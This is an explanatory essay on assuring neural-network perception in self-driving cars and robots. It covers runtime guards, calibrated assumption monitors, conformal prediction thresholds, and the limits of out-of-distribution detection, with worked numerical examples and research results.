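Their verdict concerns only what engineers can demonstrate, so the design may still prevent accidents. A dangerous manoeuvre gets through only if the planner proposes it and it looks safe in the guard's model. If the main network misses a pedestrian and the guard's network detects her, the guard can brake. But engineers cannot say how often this will happen without knowing whether the two networks fail on the same scenes. The guard also blocks safe manoeuvres whenever its network detects an object that is not there.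 Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can manage separate models without such false alarms.

They prefer to combine different perception systems into one world model (design 6). Comparing the systems reveals disagreements, and their diversity gives some reason to trust the model. But combining them can also create errors. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the lidar classifications changed between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". Jha and colleagues explain that the tracking software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so the car never correctly predicted her path.

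Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's method of combining sensors particularly poor. They say that developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to assure those either. The accident also shows a weakness in ranking design 6 above design 5, because software that merges two results can discard the correct one, which a guard with its own model can still act on. Design 6 gives fewer false alarms, and design 5 gives more protection against faulty merging. Which matters more depends on how well the merging works.

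### The nuclear ladder

Designs 4 and 7 include action guards that engineers cannot assure, or can assure only weakly. Bloomfield and Rushby justify them by comparison with nuclear power plants, which usually have a ladder of three systems:

- The control system runs the plant efficiently and safely from day to day.
- The limitation system intervenes when the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and keeps it running.
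- The shutdown system stops the reactor if the plant leaves that range.

Engineers build all three carefully, but only the shutdown system has to guarantee the required level of safety. The limitation system is there to reduce the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, and it can do this without strong assurance.

In a car, a learned main system would take the place of the control system, a second learned system focused on safety would act as the limitation system, and a conventional emergency guard would act as the shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard cannot distinguish a box from any other obstacle, so it would brake hard at the last moment. The learned safety system would also treat the object as an unknown obstacle, but it would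 do so earlier and could change lanes, so the emergency guard would not need to brake.

A single monitor has to avoid both misses and frequent alarms. In the ladder, the last layer is responsible for safety, and the learned layers above it keep its interventions rare. Suppose the main system alone would trigger emergency braking once every 100 hours, and the learned safety system resolves nine out of ten of these situations in advance. Emergency braking would then occur once every 1,000 hours. If the learned safety system stopped working, braking would return to once every 100 hours. The ride would be worse, but the assured guard would still respond to each dangerous situation.

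The learned safety system does add another unprovable claim about perception, which is the objection raised against every added monitor. But this claim is much weaker, and engineers can check it by counting interventions.

The argument holds only if the last layer can handle every hazard that the upper layers let through and almost never fails. If it covers only forward collisions, the car relies entirely on the learned layers to avoid a side collision at a junction, and the assurance of the whole system is as weak as theirs. A real guard occasionally fails, and each additional demand on it is another chance of failure, so the performance of the upper layers affects safety as well as comfort.

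The upper layers also do little to reduce the last layer's false alarms. If a radar reflection makes the emergency guard brake when there is no obstacle, the learned systems have nothing to steer around and cannot prevent the braking, so reducing these alarms requires a better last layer.

### Guards for very narrow conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby propose to improve the last layer by replacing one general guard with several specialised ones (design 8). Each guard would cover a micro-ODD, a much narrower set of conditions than an ordinary operational design domain. In slow traffic, the guard could be a forward radar connected to the emergency brakes. On a highway, it could look further ahead with cameras, process the images with conventional methods instead of machine learning, and respond by reducing speed.

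Engineers normally choose an ODD according to where they want the car to drive, but they would choose a micro-ODD according to what a particular guard can reliably detect and handle. Bloomfield and Rushby expect each guard to be safer within its own conditions, with fewer false alarms and gentler interventions, than a single guard covering all the conditions. They present this as an idea for research and report no experiments.

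A detector has to determine which conditions apply and switch to the matching guard, and its errors can be serious. Suppose the traffic guard's radar looks 60 m ahead. That is more than enough at 20 m/s, when the car needs 33.3 m to stop, but at 35 m/s (126 km/h) the car needs 102 m. If the detector selects the traffic guard at this higher speed, the guard brakes 60 m before a stationary obstacle and the car hits it at about 22 m/s, or 81 km/h.

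The detector therefore needs strong assurance too, and its judgement about the current conditions is another form of perception. Bloomfield and Rushby think the task is simple enough to do without AI, or with AI that engineers could credibly trust. This is plausible where the car can tell conditions apart using quantities it measures directly. The mistake in the example would be easy to prevent, because wheel sensors give the car's speed and a map with satellite positioning gives the type of road. It is less plausible for conditions such as "no low sun" or "no spray from the truck ahead", which may determine whether a camera-based guard works. The detector would then have to recognise from sensor data when those sensors can be trusted, which is the original difficulty with monitors. Micro-ODDs help to the extent that engineers can define them by speed, position and other easily measured quantities.

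### Does the objection prove too much?

Defenders of guards can reply more generally that every machine, including a monitor, relies on some premise about the world that nobody can prove mathematically. If such a premise made a guard impossible to assure, it would also make lifts and ordinary car brakes impossible to assure. Engineers do assure those, so an unprovable premise does not by itself rule out assurance.

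Research on software requirements explains why the premise is unavoidable. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates three statements. The requirement R describes what should happen in the world, the specification S describes what the machine does at its inputs and outputs, and the environment assertion E describes how the world behaves regardless of the machine. Engineers must show that R follows from E and S together, which Jackson writes as E, S ⊢ R.

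One of his examples is a lift. The requirement is that the car stops at the requested floor. The machine cannot observe the car directly, only a sensor that switches on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. After the motor stops, the car rises another 8 inches. The specification is therefore to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on, and the lift stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn parts let the car coast for 12 inches, the software still meets its specification, but the lift stops 3.75 inches above the floor.

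In the braking example, E includes the assumptions about the brakes and the 6.7 m, and no proof about the controller can establish either.

Summarising *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), which she wrote with Jackson, Zave says that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". Engineers also need to link the formal terms in a requirement to the world. They do this with a "designation", an informal description of what a basic formal term means, according to the paper's definitions as given in *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo page for a software course. Every chain of formal definitions therefore ends in ordinary language and human judgement.

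Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, reached a similar conclusion by studying accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon. Officers discounted the warning, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York.

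Smith argued that a proof of the warning software would not have prevented the error. Such a proof shows that a program agrees with its specification, but both rely on the same simplified model of the world, and the designers' model left out the moon. He proposed the term "relative consistency" in place of "proof of correctness". He also thought that nobody had a theory of how any computer system's models relate to the world.

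Smith's account supports the reply because it applies to all software, not only neural networks. The missing definition of a pedestrian is one instance of a general gap, and engineers have built dependable machines despite it. The reply therefore refutes the strongest form of the objection, that a leftover premise about the world makes assurance impossible, but it does not show that all such premises are equally easy to defend.

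### Why brakes are easier to test than images

Critics can answer that engineers have much better evidence for the premise about the brakes than for the one about the images. Brake performance depends mainly on a few quantities, such as speed, load, temperature, tyre condition and road surface, and testers can vary each over its whole range. They don't need to test every value, since a car that stops as predicted at 19 m/s and at 21 m/s will also do so at 20 m/s. Engineers can explain why from the physics, and can also use it to predict where the brakes will perform badly, for example on ice.

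A camera image consists of millions of numbers, and no comparable theory connects them with the distance to an obstacle. Jha and colleagues describe neural networks as extremely sophisticated curve fitting. Developers hope that a network that is correct on its training images will also be correct on similar ones, but adversarial examples show that changing a few pixels can be enough to make it wrong. A test on one image is therefore weaker evidence about similar images than a brake test is about similar braking conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument about prior confidence also implies that engineers can draw strong conclusions from a modest number of tests of brakes they understand, but need far more tests to reach the same conclusion about a network they do not understand.

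Feedback is also better for brakes than for perception. A car can measure its own deceleration while it brakes and detect within a fraction of a second that it is getting 4 m/s² instead of 6. Smith gives a similar example of an industrial robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt and uses force sensors to check whether its model was right. A distance estimate gets no such check until the car is close to the obstacle, when it may be too late to stop.

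Jackson's own advice supports the rejoinder. He recommends that engineers build requirements only on things that people or machines can recognise reliably and unambiguously. A key press on a keyboard qualifies because the hardware was designed to settle whether it happened, but whether one car "hit" another can be debatable. A drone's measured position is close to the keyboard case, while "the image contains a pedestrian" is much further from it. Smith draws a related distinction, saying that modelling works best in "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relationships are clear in advance.

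The reply and the rejoinder are compatible, and together they support using guards that Bloomfield and Rushby would call assured. Every safety argument ends in some premise about the world, so engineers should choose the premise they can test best. Replacing "the network recognises every pedestrian" with "the navigation error is at most 5 m" makes the problem much smaller. Adding a second learned network replaces one premise about images with another, so the critics' objection still mostly applies.

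Simulation, which Jha and colleagues want to use to find systemic faults, does less to close this gap than it may seem to. Smith objects to it in general because simulators also rest on models. A simulator can show that software misreads the simulated world, but not that the real world has a feature nobody put into the simulator. He thinks nothing can replace experience in actual use, and he expects some failures during it.

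Radar falls between the navigation receiver and the camera network in how easily it can be assured. Engineers understand it well, and it supplies the distance measurement for many emergency-braking guards. But Thule was a radar station without any neural network, and its designers still failed to account for the moon. Before giving a car guard control, engineers can look for such oversights by installing it disconnected from the brakes and recording each time it would have braked. False alarms are easy to recognise, because the driver continues safely past the supposed obstacle. Misses are rarer and harder to find, but some will show up when a driver brakes hard and the guard has registered nothing.

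## The case that calibrated monitors turn the problem into a measured risk

Engineers don't need to prove anything about images to measure how often a guard would have braked unnecessarily. The third position in the dispute relies on measurements of this kind. Its supporters use a monitor to estimate how likely the safety proof's assumptions are to hold, rather than to prove that perception is correct, and they check those estimates against recorded cases.

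Ruchkin and colleagues, who verified the pipeline-following underwater vehicle, argue that the probability that the proof's assumptions hold is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe. The proof guarantees safety whenever its assumptions hold, and the vehicle may also be safe when they do not, like the car that misjudges an obstacle 200 m away. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea into a framework in which engineers write the assumptions as a logical formula, build a monitor for each one, and combine the monitors' outputs into a single confidence.

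### Writing the guarantee as a formula

Verifiers divide the possible starting states and model parameters, such as noise levels, into small boxes and try to prove safety for each box. The system then needs to assume that its actual starting state and parameters fall in a box where the proof succeeded. The verifiers break this assumption into parts that a monitor can check, combined using "and", "or" and "not".

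For the underwater vehicle, three parts always matter. The vehicle must be in a state the proof covers, respond to commands as the model predicts, and read its position relative to the pipeline accurately. The other parts depend on the obstacle detector:

- If the detector reports an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and its estimated distance must be within ε of the true one.
- If the detector reports nothing, there must be no obstacle. The distance error is irrelevant, because the controller does not use a distance.

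(The formula in the position paper swaps the conditions on false and missed detections, but the explanation beside it gives them as above.) If engineers required every assumption to hold at all times, the confidence would drop whenever an irrelevant assumption became doubtful.

### Calibrating each monitor

Each monitor outputs a number between 0 and 1. It is calibrated if the assumption holds 90% of the times it outputs 0.9, and likewise for other values. Raw outputs are rarely calibrated, so Ruchkin and colleagues correct them with Platt scaling, which adjusts the outputs using two fitted parameters. Fitting these parameters requires a record of past outputs and whether the assumption held each time, so engineers need the ground truth for fitting but not while the system runs.

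The framework uses three measures of miscalibration. The expected error is the average gap between reported confidence and observed frequency, and the maximum error is the largest gap. The conservative error counts only overconfidence, because a monitor that is too pessimistic causes false alarms but no misses.

Calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. If an assumption holds 90% of the time, a monitor that always outputs 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish moments when the assumption holds from moments when it fails. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a monitor gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen moment when the assumption holds than to one when it fails, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

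### Combining the confidences

If the proof needs two assumptions at once, the simplest combination is to multiply their confidences M₁ and M₂, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Suppose the two monitors have maximum calibration errors e₁ and e₂. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the expected error of the product is at most

√(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂,

or 4e₁e₂ if that is larger. If both maximum errors are 0.05 and both outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025, or about 0.14. For a weighted average of the confidences, the corresponding bound is never below 0.5, which makes it almost useless.

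The bound on overconfidence is weaker. When the product of the two confidences is x, and x is larger than both errors, both assumptions hold with probability at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). In the same example, a product of 0.9 guarantees a probability of only 0.85², or about 0.72. Even if both monitors are perfectly calibrated, the guarantee is only 0.81, because the proof uses only the fact that each monitor's confidence is at least x.

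The verified proof extends these results from the assumptions to safety. If the combined monitor overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most a given amount, it overstates the probability of safety by at most the same amount. The expected error can grow by two further terms, one for safe behaviour that the model leaves out and one for safe behaviour that continues after an assumption fails.

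All the bounds also require the two assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues consider this requirement cautious unless the assumptions share a cause of failure, but the effect of a shared cause depends on the formula that combines them. Suppose heavy rain breaks two assumptions in the same 10% of moments. If the proof needs both, assuming independence gives 81% when the true figure is 90%, which errs on the safe side. If the proof needs only one, as in "the camera or the radar is accurate", assuming independence gives 99% when the true figure is still 90%, so the calculated risk is ten times too low.

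### Two simulated tests

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the framework in two simulations. In the first, a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill within 110 time steps, which it can do only by driving up the opposite slope first to gain speed. In some runs the hill is steeper than the proof assumes. In the second, the underwater vehicle approaches the pipeline, has to turn sharply, and must stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One of the vehicle's fins has a 33% chance of getting stuck.

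Each proof assumes that the vehicle's state is one the proof covers and that recent measurements fit the model. The data came from 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle. The researchers calibrated the monitors on a random half, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The table shows how well the confidences predicted actual safety.

| Monitor | Car: expected error | Car: AUC | Underwater vehicle: expected error | Underwater vehicle: AUC |
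|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Model fit only | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product of both | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped with the car. For the underwater vehicle, the product was only slightly better than the state monitor alone. Logistic regression did best there, but it needs data recorded from both monitors at the same time, so teams cannot develop the monitors separately.

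The product also overstated the chance of safety, by up to 0.18 in both studies when Ruchkin and colleagues sorted its outputs into ten confidence levels. They then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty on overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overconfidence but raised the expected error from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, the overconfidence hardly changed, because the model-fit monitor became less reliable at confidences above 0.9. The researchers suggest treating such confidences as an early warning and leaving the final decision about safety to something else.

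The studies provide little evidence about cameras, because both generate measurements from formulas with added error and neither uses a network to interpret images. The assumptions were also closely tied to safety. After an assumption failed, the chance of staying safe was only 18% for the car and 6% for the underwater vehicle. If a car often exceeded a perception bound without harm, the monitor's confidence would be a much poorer predictor of accidents.

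### Alarms with a guaranteed miss rate

A confidence value can trigger an alarm only after someone chooses a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold by ranking past cases. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses it to build warning systems whose miss rate stays below a chosen limit.

In the braking example, engineers collect 99 labelled scenes in which perception overestimated the distance by more than 6.7 m. They run the monitor on each scene and record its score, where a higher score means more suspicion. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score is at or above it.

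If the error again exceeds 6.7 m in a new scene of the same kind, that scene's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the old scores. The monitor misses the scene only if its score is below the fifth lowest old score, which would put it in one of the five lowest places. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 5%.

With n past cases and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the limit on the miss rate is k/(n + 1). The limit can't go below 1/(n + 1) unless the monitor raises an alarm on everything. Luo and colleagues also prove that too few cases force false alarms. With T dangerous cases and a miss rate limited to m, any warning rule that uses only the ranking of the scores raises false alarms in at least a fraction 1 − (1 + T)m of safe situations. With nine cases and a 5% limit, that is at least half of them.

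The argument does not depend on what the score means. Luo and colleagues showed this with a system that predicts whether a robot's grasp of an object will fail. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. When they replaced its score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

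This weakens the critics' objection that someone has to prove a connection between the monitor's stand-in property and the truth. A poor stand-in now makes the monitor raise too many alarms rather than making it unsafe, and engineers can count the alarms on any road.

The 5% is an average, however, and it can hide three things:

- It averages over the possible sets of 99 scenes. If engineers draw the scenes independently, about one set in 20 leads to a threshold whose true miss rate is above 9%.
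- It averages over all dangerous scenes. A monitor that misses 2% of them by day and 32% at night still meets the limit if one in ten occurs at night.
- It applies to each case separately, so misses can cluster. Luo and colleagues think this matters little to individual drivers, who rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet.

### Applications to perception

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, apply the method directly to a perception error bound. They choose the largest error their controller can tolerate and use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold of an out-of-distribution detector, so that it catches larger errors with high probability. In their simulator, a network trained on clear mornings guides an aircraft taxiing down a runway. The network's estimates deteriorate as soon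 as it starts to rain, and without a monitor all 20 simulated aircraft run off the runway. Calibrating the monitor for the new conditions took orders of magnitude fewer samples than training the network. The guarantee also covers the fallback, because the controller only makes moves from which a safe fallback remains possible.

A vehicle processes thousands of frames during a run, so a guarantee for one frame has limited use. Sinha and colleagues therefore treat a whole run as one case. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does the same for a monitor that detects particular events in camera images. Its threshold is set so that, with a chosen probability, the monitor detects the event at every moment it is present in a new run.

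Engineers can also use conformal prediction to find the error bound ε itself. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) computes one radius that, with a chosen probability, contains the estimation error at every sampling time of a run. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges the outlines of detected obstacles until they cover the true ones, and passes the enlarged outlines to the controller. ε is then calculated rather than guessed, but it may be larger than the controller can tolerate.

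Some conformal guarantees limit false alarms but not misses. For example, the robot failure detector in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) is calibrated only on successful runs, so its guarantee does not cover failures it overlooks.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how limiting missed objects affects false detections in camera images. They used an existing object detector without retraining it and changed only the confidence threshold above which it reports an object, aiming to miss at most 20% of the labelled objects on average. On a small collection of traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, they calibrated a separate threshold for each condition on half of its images and tested it on the rest. The detector then missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects in each condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. With a single threshold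 for all conditions, it missed 25.1% in fog.

The results were much worse at night, when a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects in a larger driving data set. Separate night thresholds brought the misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, and no controller could brake for all of those. The study is an unfinished project report, and a car that misses one object in five is far from safe. But it shows that the guarantee can hold while the detector becomes useless, just as the guarantee held for Luo and colleagues' random numbers.

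### Labels and exchangeability

A conformal guarantee is only as good as its labels. In the braking example, engineers can get labels from a precise reference sensor, because the true distance is a physical quantity. For object detection, people have to supply the labels. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) reports two images on which its guarantee appeared to fail. In one, the annotators had labelled a statue as a person. The other contained books, which annotators sometimes mark one by one and sometimes as a block.

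The measured risk is therefore the risk of disagreeing with the annotators, and the critics are right that the annotators' unwritten definition of a person takes the place of the missing specification. But the annotators only have to judge the scenes that engineers collected, which is easier than stating in advance what counts as a person in every possible image.

The guarantee also requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. This is a weaker condition than independence. Luo and colleagues calibrate on a single trajectory from each recorded driving scene, and the guarantee then holds for each new trajectory separately, even if several come from the same drive.

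Many ordinary changes break exchangeability. If all 99 scenes come from clear days, a night scene is not equally likely to take every place in the ranking. Retraining the network changes which scenes it gets wrong, so engineers have to find its dangerous errors again. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* also requires the calibration runs to come from the same closed loop as later runs, so a new controller can invalidate them.

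In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), Feldman, Harp and colleagues describe a monitor that warns test pilots a quarter of a second before an aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration. They calibrated it on 50 simulated unsafe flights, repeated this with ten different data sets, and tested it on 500 flights. The miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. But exchangeability held by design, because the test flights came from the same simulator as the calibration flights, and the monitor uses the aircraft's motion and control positions, not camera images.

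### Methods for changing conditions

Researchers have several ways to keep a guarantee when conditions change, and each brings an assumption of its own:

- **Separate thresholds.** Taylor and colleagues calibrate one for each kind of weather. The vehicle then has to know the current weather, and their estimators, which used only the camera, could not reliably pick out fog. Cases within each condition still have to be exchangeable.
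- **Weighting.** Engineers can give more weight to past cases that resemble the present one. The guarantee then loosens according to how far the new conditions differ from the old ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that this distance is unknown in practice, so the weights rest on judgement.
- **Recalibration.** Luo and colleagues consider new data affordable, since most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe cases. Sinha and colleagues likewise propose a few trials before deployment, for example when an aircraft trained on American runways moves to Europe. Someone has to notice the change in advance and be able to measure the truth in the new setting.

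The guarantee still holds if dangerous cases become more or less frequent, as long as they remain of the same kind, because the threshold depends only on those cases. Deciding whether they remain of the same kind is close to out-of-distribution detection.

### How much data rare failures demand

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If engineers observe no failures, they can rule out with 95% confidence every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a thousand trials without a failure, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

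Aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion hours is far stricter. Bloomfield and Rushby trace it to the requirement that no such failure be expected during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the limit would take three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

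A calibrated monitor does not have to meet the target alone, but collecting its calibration data in ordinary operation still takes about as many hours as the average time between undetected errors that it can guarantee. Suppose perception exceeds its error bound once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 100. An undetected error then occurs about once in 10,000 hours, but guaranteeing the 1% miss rate requires at least 99 labelled errors, which take about 9,900 hours to collect. The same holds for any error rate, and better perception does not help because its errors take longer to collect. A guarantee of one undetected error per billion hours would need about a billion hours of labelled data.

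Engineers can reduce this figure in two ways. First, they can take into account that not every undetected error causes an accident. If only one in a thousand does, a million hours would be enough, but they would also need evidence for that fraction. Second, they can collect dangerous cases on purpose, for example by simulating them or by driving mainly in conditions where the network often fails. Luo and colleagues note that the guarantee allows unsafe cases to be over-represented in the calibration data. But these cases must still be exchangeable with the errors that occur in operation, and engineers cannot confirm this for failures so rare that they have hardly seen any.

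## Does a familiar input mean a correct perception?

Conformal guarantees depend on new scenes resembling the recorded ones. Similarly, OOD detectors depend on the perception network being accurate on images that resemble its training data. Researchers can test this second assumption on labelled data, because they know where each image came from and whether the network got it right.

### Two sets of inputs

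Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate two sets that are easy to confuse. Let f(x) be the network's answer for an input x, and Ω(x) the right answer. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

For distance estimates, exact equality would be too strict, so the scope, D_f, should contain every image whose estimate lies within ε of the truth. The in-distribution set, D_ID, contains every input drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A perfect error detector raises an alarm for every input outside D_f, and a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector raises one for every input outside D_ID.

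The two sets can differ in two ways:

- **Errors on familiar inputs.** The image resembles the training data, but the network gets it wrong. A perfect OOD detector passes the error, which is a miss.
- **Correct answers on unfamiliar inputs.** The image is unlike the training data, but the network gets it right anyway. A perfect OOD detector rejects it, which is a false alarm.

False alarms of this kind don't occur when the image shows something the network has no label for, because a classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog" is always wrong about a frog. The network can still make errors on familiar inputs.

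Guérin and colleagues call the model scope unambiguous, which is true in testing, where testers can run the network on labelled images. On the road, the ground truth Ω is unavailable, so determining the model scope requires the same specification that was missing in the first place. D_ID seems to avoid this problem because it is defined using only the training data.

### Where familiarity ends

D_ID has no agreed boundary. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They brightened the test images and ran a classifier on each version. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, 80.4% at brightness factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4.

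These figures don't show where the images stop being familiar. At brightness factor 2, the network gets four in five images right but makes three times as many errors as on the originals. A perfect OOD detector would reject all of these images if they count as unfamiliar and accept all of them if they count as familiar. At the highest brightness, it is unclear whether a washed-out picture of a dog still shows a dog.

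Other definitions of a familiar input also have problems. One research group asked two people to label images as out-of-distribution and kept those on which both agreed, but images that look strange to people are not necessarily the ones a network gets wrong. Another definition counts an image as familiar if it lies geometrically between the training images. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that this almost never happens with data as high-dimensional as images. Under this definition, even ordinary test images would count as unfamiliar, and only the training images are certain to be familiar.

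The clearest definition Guérin and colleagues find is that a set of images is out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. Engineers could use this definition to notice a gradual decline in performance. But it applies only to whole sets of images, and a monitor has to judge single frames. It also defines familiarity in terms of accuracy, so familiarity in this sense cannot be independent evidence that the network is accurate.

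### A perfect OOD detector

A sharp boundary would still leave the errors inside it. To find out how many there are, Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that never confuses familiar images with unfamiliar ones. They used three collections of small images as familiar data: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with more classes, and SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. They combined each collection with nine unfamiliar sets:

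- three with classes the network had no label for,
- three with the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelating,
- three with adversarial versions of the test images.

This gave 27 data sets, or 54 test cases across two network designs (DenseNet and ResNet). The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could give the simulated detector the right answer every time.

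They then counted how many of the network's errors this detector would have caught. For new classes, the median share over 18 cases was below 93%, so in at least half the cases more than 7% of the errors got through, all of them on familiar images. The share was lower still for altered and adversarial images. Because the network gets many of those images right, errors on familiar images make up more of the total, and the detector also rejected many correct answers.

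The share of errors an OOD detector catches also depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the test. In the related task of recognising unknown classes, researchers typically test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, according to *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Suppose a network gets 5% of familiar images wrong and all unfamiliar ones. In a balanced test, a perfect OOD detector catches 1/1.05 of the errors, or 95%. If only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, the same detector catches 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or 17%. A car on its usual roads is closer to the second case.

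Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Two examine the activity in one of the network's last layers, and four calculate a score from its outputs. The researchers ranked the monitors across the 54 cases by how well they recognised unfamiliar images and again by how well they recognised errors, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which raises an alarm when the network's activity leaves the range recorded in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors. The ranking for unfamiliar images did not show this, so a developer who relied on it could choose the wrong monitor. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, and did not study how a developer would find it.

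Developers normally use all training images as examples of safe inputs, including those the network gets wrong. The ResNet misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Leaving out such images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while about 68% of its alarms were justified either way. The improvement comes from information about where the network fails, which a pure familiarity check does not use.

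These 2022 results come from networks that classified objects in small images and did not estimate distances, so the percentages do not apply to a car. A car's perception system can still be wrong about a familiar image, though, and even a perfect OOD detector would not flag that error.

### What common detectors measure

Real OOD detectors are far from perfect, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that small changes cannot fix the usual designs. Most of these designs use the features or outputs of a network trained only to tell familiar classes apart. That training does not require the network to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

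Feature-based detectors measure how far the network's internal activity for a new image is from its activity for training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. Its activity for dogs was almost the same as its activity for cats. A standard distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than random guessing.

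Uncertainty-based detectors measure how unsure the network is about its label. They tend to reject familiar photographs that show several objects, where more than one label is right, and to pass unfamiliar images that the network labels confidently. Li and colleagues tested detectors of this type on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When set to pass 95% of the familiar images, the detectors also passed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

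Li and colleagues also tried the usual remedies:

- **Larger networks** help slowly. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, a simple classifier that had seen examples of both kinds of image stayed more than 0.05 below a perfect AUC on a hard data set.
- **An extra "other" class** works only for objects similar to the examples in it. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.
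- **Training the network to be unsure about outliers** reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- **Measuring the network's uncertainty about its own parameters** becomes less useful as the training set grows, because that uncertainty shrinks even though unfamiliar objects still exist.

Developers want a network that gives the same answer in fog as in sunshine, but the better they succeed, the harder it is to detect the fog from the network's outputs.

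Li and colleagues test whether detectors recognise a change of distribution, not whether they recognise errors, so these failures do not all matter equally for safety. An alarm on a familiar photograph with two objects wrongly marks it as unfamiliar, but it may still be a sensible warning that the label is unreliable. Accepting the dogs is worse, because the network can only call them airplanes, cats or trucks, so any label it gives them is wrong.

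Dietterich and Guyer had earlier proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain how some detectors of unknown classes work. These detectors use a classifier's outputs, such as the highest probability it gives to any known class. According to the hypothesis, they succeed by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. If that is right, they should fail on images that contain both familiar and new features. In a street scene with an ordinary car and an unknown object on the road, for example, the car would supply enough familiar features for a high score. The hypothesis is an empirical explanation of one family of detectors and does not rule out better ones.

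### Limits from learning theory

Theorists have asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They usually apply the standard of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires that an algorithm given enough examples will, with high probability, find a detector almost as good as the best one available. This standard is harder to meet when detecting unfamiliar inputs than in ordinary classification, because the test data may come from classes that do not occur in training.

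Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, derives a necessary condition for detection to be learnable and uses it to prove that learning is impossible in some settings. One obstacle is that unfamiliar inputs may look the same as familiar ones, in which case no amount of training data can separate them. Fang adds that some of the conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in several practical settings.

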